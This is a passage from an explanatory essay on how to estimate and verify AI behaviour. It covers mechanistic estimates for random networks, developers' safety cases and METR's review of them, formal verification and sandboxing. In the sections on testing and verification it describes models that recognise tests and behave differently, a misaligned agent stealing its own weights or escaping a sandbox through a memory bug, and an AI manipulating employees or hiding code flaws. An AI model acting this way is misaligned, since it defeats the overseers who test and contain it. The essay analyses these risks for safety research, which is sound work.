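
A small circuit shows how such an estimate differs from both a proof and a sample. The circuit takes three random bits and outputs

(x₁ and x₂) and (x₂ and x₃)

It outputs "true" only if all three bits are true, so the probability is 1/8. Suppose we know only that each bracket is true with probability 1/4.

- A proof from this fact alone can show that the answer is between 0 and 1/4.
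- A sample of 10,000 inputs will usually give a result within about 0.007 of 1/8, without showing why.
- A simple mechanistic estimate treats the brackets as independent and gives 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16.

The mechanistic estimate is wrong because x₂ appears in both brackets. Once someone points this out, the estimate becomes 1/8. Until then, the estimator assumes that the parts are unrelated, which a proof would have to justify. A mechanistic estimate can therefore be much more precise than a proof, but it can also be false. Unlike a sampling estimate, it isn't based on observing what the circuit does.

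### The result on wide random networks

In May 2026 researchers at the Center published *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026), which describes a case where this kind of reasoning beats sampling. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a simple network in which every unit in a layer connects to every unit in the next. The researchers estimated the average output over random Gaussian inputs for MLPs with random weights, as they are before training.

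The earlier network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) shows the basic idea. If x follows a standard normal distribution, we can calculate that each ReLU has an average output of 1/√(2π), or about 0.399, so the average of y is about 0.798. An estimate of that average from 10,000 sampled inputs would typically be off by about 0.006.

For deeper networks, the algorithm has to track more than averages, because the next layer's output depends on the whole distribution of its inputs. The algorithm describes that distribution by its cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the averages, and the second-order ones measure how much the values vary and how they vary together. Higher-order cumulants measure departures from a bell curve. The algorithm calculates each layer's cumulants from those of the layer before, up to some order K, and ignores most of the rest.

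The bell-curve approximation can be badly wrong in a narrow network. If we assume y follows a bell curve with the right average and spread, we estimate that it exceeds 3 about 0.013% of the time. The true figure is 0.27%, about twenty times as high. In a wide network, each unit adds up hundreds of weakly related values, and such sums are usually close to a bell curve.

Wu and colleagues proved that, for a fixed number of layers, their best algorithm matches the accuracy of sampling with fewer operations. The saving grows in proportion to the number of units per layer. The theorem requires independent Gaussian weights, a fairly small target error, and polynomials in place of ReLUs, although the experiments used ReLUs. The theorem limits the average error over random choices of the weights, so a particular network could have a much larger error.

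The networks in the experiments had 256 units per layer. With the same amount of arithmetic, the best versions of the algorithm had a squared error about 1,000 times smaller than sampling did for two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times smaller for four. With eight layers, the algorithm did worse than sampling once it tracked fourth-order cumulants. The true averages came from running each network on about 17 billion random inputs, so the evidence for these results also depends on sampling.

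The algorithm did especially well on rare events. In one test with four-layer networks, it used about as much arithmetic as 5,695 samples would. Its error was under 30% even for events with a probability of about one in 570,000, which that many samples would almost always miss.

These comparisons count arithmetic operations, not running time. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that the algorithm is often slower than sampling on actual hardware because the researchers have not seriously tried to make it fast.

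### Deep, narrow and trained networks

Nobody yet knows whether mechanistic estimates can match sampling as the number of layers grows without limit, or as the required error shrinks at fixed width. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error is at most proportional to (L/n)ᴷ for L hidden layers of n units, which would explain why the error grows with depth and falls with width.

In 2026 the Alignment Research Center and the company AIcrowd launched a contest to improve the algorithms. The Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* promised at least $100,000 in prizes. According to a participant's survey, *A technique census of Phase 1*, the contest's networks had 256 units per layer and a depth of 32, far deeper than the networks on which the published algorithm beat sampling.

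Trained networks are harder still, because training can create the kind of complicated relationships between units that the algorithm ignores. The Alignment Research Center expects that an estimator for trained networks would need information about which relationships matter, updated after every training step.

In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) of the Center described earlier experiments on trained language models with one to four layers. Methods that changed the input text to make a rare output more likely did better than the Center's method, which used the model's internal values. Parulekar and Liu have since had more success with internal values, but their method still relies on random sampling.

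A further objection is that a model trained on real data can't be explained from its weights alone. Suppose a language model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris". Analysing the weights can't establish that the answer is correct, because that depends on a fact about the world. Any estimate of how often the model is right must therefore use some facts like this as empirical premises. But if any regularity can be a premise, then so can "the model behaves well whenever we test it", and the estimate would rely on induction from past behaviour, as sampling does.

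The reply is that the premises should describe only the data. Given those facts, computation determines the model's behaviour, and the explanation must cover all of that computation. The estimator should also prefer simple premises. "Paris is the capital of France" is simple, but a statement that the model always behaves well may be about as complicated as the model itself.

This is a reasonable division, but it is still only a plan. *Returning to ARC*, a 2026 post by the Center's executive director, lists separating "learning about the environment" from "testing computational machinery" among the goals the Center has not yet achieved. The post gives the Center about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. It also gives a less than 50% chance that explaining a network's behaviour is not much harder than training the network to produce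 it.

### What each method guarantees

| Method | Conclusion | How certain | Main premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised smoothing | The smoothed classifier gives the same answer everywhere within R | 99.9% for each certificate, if α = 0.001 | The noise is independent and Gaussian |
| Harmful answers: lower bound | A harmful answer has at least this probability | certain | The definition of harm is right, and the prompt and settings match those in use |
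| Harmful answers: upper bound | A harmful answer has at most this probability | 95% | The same, and the sampled answers are independent |
| Compact proof | Average accuracy is at least this high | certain | The inputs in use follow the distribution in the proof |
| Mechanistic estimate | The average output is close to this value | no guarantee for a particular network | The network is wide, shallow and random, and its inputs are Gaussian |

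For smoothing, the 99.9% confidence refers to the random noise. A user who wants more certainty can repeat the procedure with fresh noise and use the smaller radius, which is too large only if both radii are. This happens at most once in a million times. The confidence in the upper bound on harmful answers refers to the sampled answers, so the tester can increase it in a similar way.

For the mechanistic estimate, the randomness is in the network's weights, so repeating the calculation on the same network gives the same result, even if that result is wrong. If the network is unusual, or if someone has chosen its weights to produce a wrong estimate, the calculation may not reveal the error. Sampling still could, unless the error comes from an event too rare to appear in the sample.

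## Could proofs assure the safety of advanced AI systems?

Proofs can already assure some properties of the software that AI systems write and run on. Nobody has proved that an advanced AI system will behave safely, and nobody has a complete mathematical statement of what such a proof would have to show. Developers therefore support their safety claims mainly with tests.

### How developers argue that a model is safe

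Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is an example of such an argument. One part concerns misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and that it would very likely have noticed severe misalignment across a model's whole behaviour. It also argues that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from misalignment that appears only in some situations. The evidence includes experience with earlier models and an assessment of current models' behaviour.

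Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" previously, as the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report: Reading It For The Cybers* (2026) points out.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a review of this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) guessed that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because they thought the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because the safeguards or alignment training had worked. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

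So the evidence gave some support to the claim that the models lacked certain abilities, but much less to any claim about how they would choose to act. A safety argument that relies on limited abilities weakens as models become more capable.

The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact what they wrote. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

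Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the AI industry has no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has made a model safer or has only taught it to do well on those benchmarks.

### Models that recognise tests

The statistics of testing assume that test inputs resemble the inputs in use, but a language model may be able to tell the two apart and behave differently. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured how well models could distinguish tests from real conversations. Given one random example of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rank the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with about 92% for people. Models have become much more capable since then.

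In March, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic report on Claude Opus 4.6. According to the summary *METR finds Anthropic's Claude Opus sabotage risk low but urges deeper analysis*, one concern was that a model's awareness of tests could weaken the evidence about its alignment. Anthropic's later report, from August, lists as a limitation that this awareness may be more common than the company believes.

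A small calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of real tasks but never on a task it recognises as a test, and that it recognises a fraction r of the tests. If recognition has nothing to do with which tasks it would fail, it fails on p(1 − r) of the tests. The zero-failure bound for n clean tests then becomes

p ≤ 3/(n(1 − r))

If a model passes all of 10,000 tests, the usual upper limit on its failure rate is 0.03%. That limit rises to 3% if the model recognises 99% of the tests as tests, and the results set no limit if it recognises all of them.

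Testers can lower r by making tests more realistic, but they also need to know what r is. They can't just count how often a model mentions that it is in a test, because it may recognise a test without mentioning it. And r may be highest for the most serious failures. An AI agent rarely gets an opportunity to steal its own weights during ordinary work, so a staged opportunity is likely to look suspicious.

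A proof about every input in a set doesn't have this weakness, as long as the set contains both the tests and the real tasks.

### The proposal for guaranteed safety

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) that the only way to be sure of controlling very powerful AI is to build it so that it provably meets requirements set by people. They expected AI itself to make this feasible by automating the proofs.

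*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) set out a general framework with three parts:

- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world;
- a *safety specification*, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable;
- a *verifier*, which produces a proof certificate that the AI system meets the specification, relative to the world model.

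The guarantee can be probabilistic. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, gives the example of a specification that limits how much an action may raise the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. Written out, it could look like this:

for every w in W, P(harm if the AI acts, according to w) − P(harm if it does nothing, according to w) ≤ δ

δ is the largest increase in risk that people will accept, and W is a set of world models, each of which assigns probabilities to events. Using a set rather than a single model allows for cases where nobody knows the right probabilities. Suppose engineers believe that a power line fails in a storm with a probability between 1% and 4%, but have no reason to prefer any value in that range. The guarantee then has to hold for every value in that range. If the real figure is 10%, the proof is still valid but does not apply to the power line.

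### Checking what an AI produces

A proof can be about an AI model's output rather than its weights. The model can write a program, a plan or a chip design together with a proof that the output meets a specification, and a small trusted checker can examine the proof. In the comments on *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, Omohundro calls this "a hugely important pattern" because people could then safely use the work of an AI they don't trust. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) makes the same point about AI models that sometimes make up nonsense.

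The approach can also work for a machine that behaves partly at random. Suppose a controller regulates the pressure in a tank that bursts at 100 bar, and the pressure can't be negative. An AI model proves that, from every safe pressure, the average pressure one minute later is no higher than the current pressure. A tank that starts at 2 bar then has at most a 2% chance of ever reaching 100 bar at a minute-by-minute reading. If the chance were 3%, and the pressure stayed at 100 bar or more once it got there, those cases alone would bring the average to at least 3 bar, but the average starts at 2 bar and never rises.

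This kind of certificate is called a supermartingale. In most real systems, the quantity that never rises on average is a complicated function of the system's state, and finding such a function can take a long search, which an AI system can do. The certificate still depends on a model of the tank, because "average pressure one minute later" means the average that the model predicts.

### Is there a good enough model of the world?

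Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that the proposal tries to go far beyond the models that structural engineers use to calculate forces in bridges, because its supporters hope to get very strong guarantees from a formal specification. Dickson also argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like the complete set of symbolic rules needed to derive such guarantees.

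Omohundro replied that physicists do have a complete theory of everyday phenomena, in the Standard Model of particle physics together with general relativity. Even if they do, the theory is of little practical use here. Another commenter pointed out that someone who knew only the fundamental theory couldn't work out how water freezes under pressure. A third, who defended Omohundro on the physics, said that supercomputers can simulate about two nuclear particles from first principles, while an oxygen nucleus has 16. Engineers instead use separate approximations for optical fibres, friction and fluids, which they check against measurements. They also overbuild to suppress the effects they can't model.

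Omohundro's other, stronger reply is that engineering disciplines already have formal models and rules for safe design, and that people can choose provably safe designs.

Ammann adds that software can keep checking the world model while the system runs and raise an alarm if observations stop fitting it. For the tank, the software might detect that the pressure is rising faster than the equations allow. This monitoring would not help with a harmful event that nobody was measuring, or one that came too quickly for anyone to react.

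These replies work best in narrow domains. Engineers can measure a tank or a power grid and test their equations against it, but an AI agent that can write to anyone on the internet affects far more than anybody can model.

### Can anyone define harm?

Participants in the workshop behind *Science of Safe AI* offered definitions of safety ranging from "an autonomous car never drives above the speed limit" to "bad things do not happen". A verifier can use the first but not the second. The participants agreed that harm depends on context. A robot that spills water in a laboratory does less harm than one that spills it in the home of a person who needs assistance.

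One commenter on Dickson's article gave an example from software, where the environment is much easier to describe than a home. It is possible to prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions at once. But to prove that the program will never trigger an unknown bug in a database server elsewhere on the internet, through a series of innocent-looking requests, somebody would need a different kind of specification. It would have to either forbid the program from affecting anything, which would make the program useless, or describe every system the program might reach, including bugs that nobody has found. The commenter thought the same problem would be far harder for synthetic DNA and its effects on human biology.

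Omohundro responds by proposing proofs about the systems that an AI might attack. If the owners of the database server prove that it has no such bug, nobody has to predict which requests an AI will send. This replaces a vague requirement on the AI with a precise one on the server. But somebody has to do this for every important system, and systems not yet replaced remain open to attack. An AI could also avoid protected systems and build its own in a hidden place, which Omohundro agreed was a "potentially huge" problem.

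People are the hardest part of the environment for a proof to cover. Suppose a bank proves that its software never makes a large payment without approval from two employees. An AI might still persuade both employees to approve one. To rule that out, the bank would need a mathematical model of how people respond to messages, and nobody has one. When another commenter asked whether a proof could show that something like a human brain would always act safely, Omohundro answered that the aim was to protect infrastructure. He also wanted to protect social mechanisms that resist manipulation, but rules such as requiring two approvals make manipulation harder without preventing it.

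Specifications also raise the political question of who decides what counts as acceptable. A proof can show that a plan keeps the added risk of a blackout below a threshold δ, but it can't show what δ should be. Ammann points out that a specification contains choices about risk and conflicting preferences, and wants the people affected to have a say in them.

### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

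The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder, started the Safeguarded AI programme in 2024 to put ideas like these into practice. It wanted to show that frontier AI could do economically valuable work under mathematical safety guarantees. It also hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper", a system that releases only outputs that pass verification.

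By May 2026 the programme's aims had changed. According to its director, Ammann, AI had progressed faster than expected, so ARIA moved £18 million from fine-tuning AI models to building tools for formal verification. Ammann also says that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient.

The tools are meant to let large numbers of AI agents write and check formal models, specifications and proofs. The tooling work is fully funded, but ARIA still had money to allocate for applications, which will start with cybersecurity. The programme ends in late 2027. ARIA has therefore moved away from seeking a general guarantee for powerful AI and towards using proofs to verify what AI produces.

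Ammann expects that as AI automates the proofs, trust will depend mostly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will need to examine carefully. The programme is therefore also looking for ways to help people find hidden assumptions and unusual cases.

### Proofs about 123 software libraries

AI-written proofs have made the most progress in software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Such work used to take experts years. Verifying the seL4 operating system kernel, for example, took 20 person-years.

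The libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by fuzzing, which means running software on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see if it crashes. Each fuzz test uses a small program that passes an input to the library. Claude proved a property of 239 of these test programs, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026):

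for every input smaller than 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion

An assertion is a check that programmers write into the code. There are more than 10¹⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs of this size, so fuzzing can try only a tiny fraction of them. While working on the proofs, Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years, and it sometimes had to fix a bug before the property became true.

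No person could read all the proofs described in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026), so trust in them rests on the checker. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude took 11 days to produce the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem, with 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate results. The difficulty of writing proofs is therefore becoming a much weaker argument against formal verification.

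The guarantees for the libraries cover only the test programs, and another program might call the same library differently. They also assume a mathematical model of Linux and of a RISC-V chip, whereas most servers use x86 chips. The same source code compiled for x86 becomes a different program and needs its own proof. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presents what may be the first published end-to-end proof about a standard type of Linux program for x86, which is harder to model than RISC-V. Both projects verified compiled code, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

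The no-crash property is also weak, since an image decoder that returned a blank picture for every file would satisfy it. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a verification company, argue that proofs have become easy to produce, so the main difficulty is now writing specifications and choosing models. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) is optimistic about formal verification but warns that people use "formally verified" to mean many different things.

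### Why is a model's conduct harder to verify?

"The program never crashes" is a precise property that applies to almost any library, but "the model never helps anyone do harm" has no agreed mathematical form. To prove the no-crash property, Claude needed to model only an operating system and a chip whose instructions have documented effects. Proving a theorem about harm would require modelling what people do with the AI's answers.

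Programs are also easier to verify because programmers divide them into functions. One can prove what each function does and then combine the results, much as Turing did in 1949. The weights of a neural network have no such divisions. If a proof fails because of a bug, a programmer can often fix a few lines and keep most of the proof, but retraining a network can change all its weights at once.

Neural network verifiers have so far handled only small language models and tiny changes to their inputs. Developers could try to make larger models easier to verify by limiting how sharply their outputs can change when their inputs change, but *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* warns that this would weaken attention. A transformer often needs to focus sharply on one token, and a strict limit would force it to spread its attention more evenly.

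A more practical option is to put verified software between the model and the world. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) describes a design in which a language model only proposes actions, such as deleting a file. A small program checks each action against conditions written by people and blocks it if it doesn't meet them. The proofs are about this program, so they hold whatever the model proposes.

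In a test with deliberately unsafe actions, the checking program blocked 67% of them, short of the 95% target but more than the 28% blocked by a simple list of forbidden patterns. It blocked none of the legitimate deletions and similar actions in the test. The other unsafe actions got through because the written conditions did not cover them, so a better proof would not have helped. However, developers could see from the program's records which conditions were missing and add them.

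### What verified software adds to AI safety

AI developers often run agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the agents can reach. If the sandbox unpacks files with a library that has a memory error, a specially made file might let an agent run commands outside the sandbox, or let an outsider take control of the agent's computer. A proof that the library has no memory errors when used as the sandbox uses it rules out attacks that exploit such errors. The proof holds even if the agent is misaligned or behaves differently when it recognises a test.

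A developer could use this kind of proof in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists formal verification as one type of evidence for such a case, alongside others such as expert judgement.

In an argument like Anthropic's, verified software would support the claim that safeguards can contain a misaligned model, but evidence that the model is unlikely to be misaligned would still have to come from tests and from studying the model. A misaligned model could also look for a fault in an unverified part of the sandbox, or do harm through actions the sandbox allows, such as sending a misleading email or writing code with a hidden flaw.
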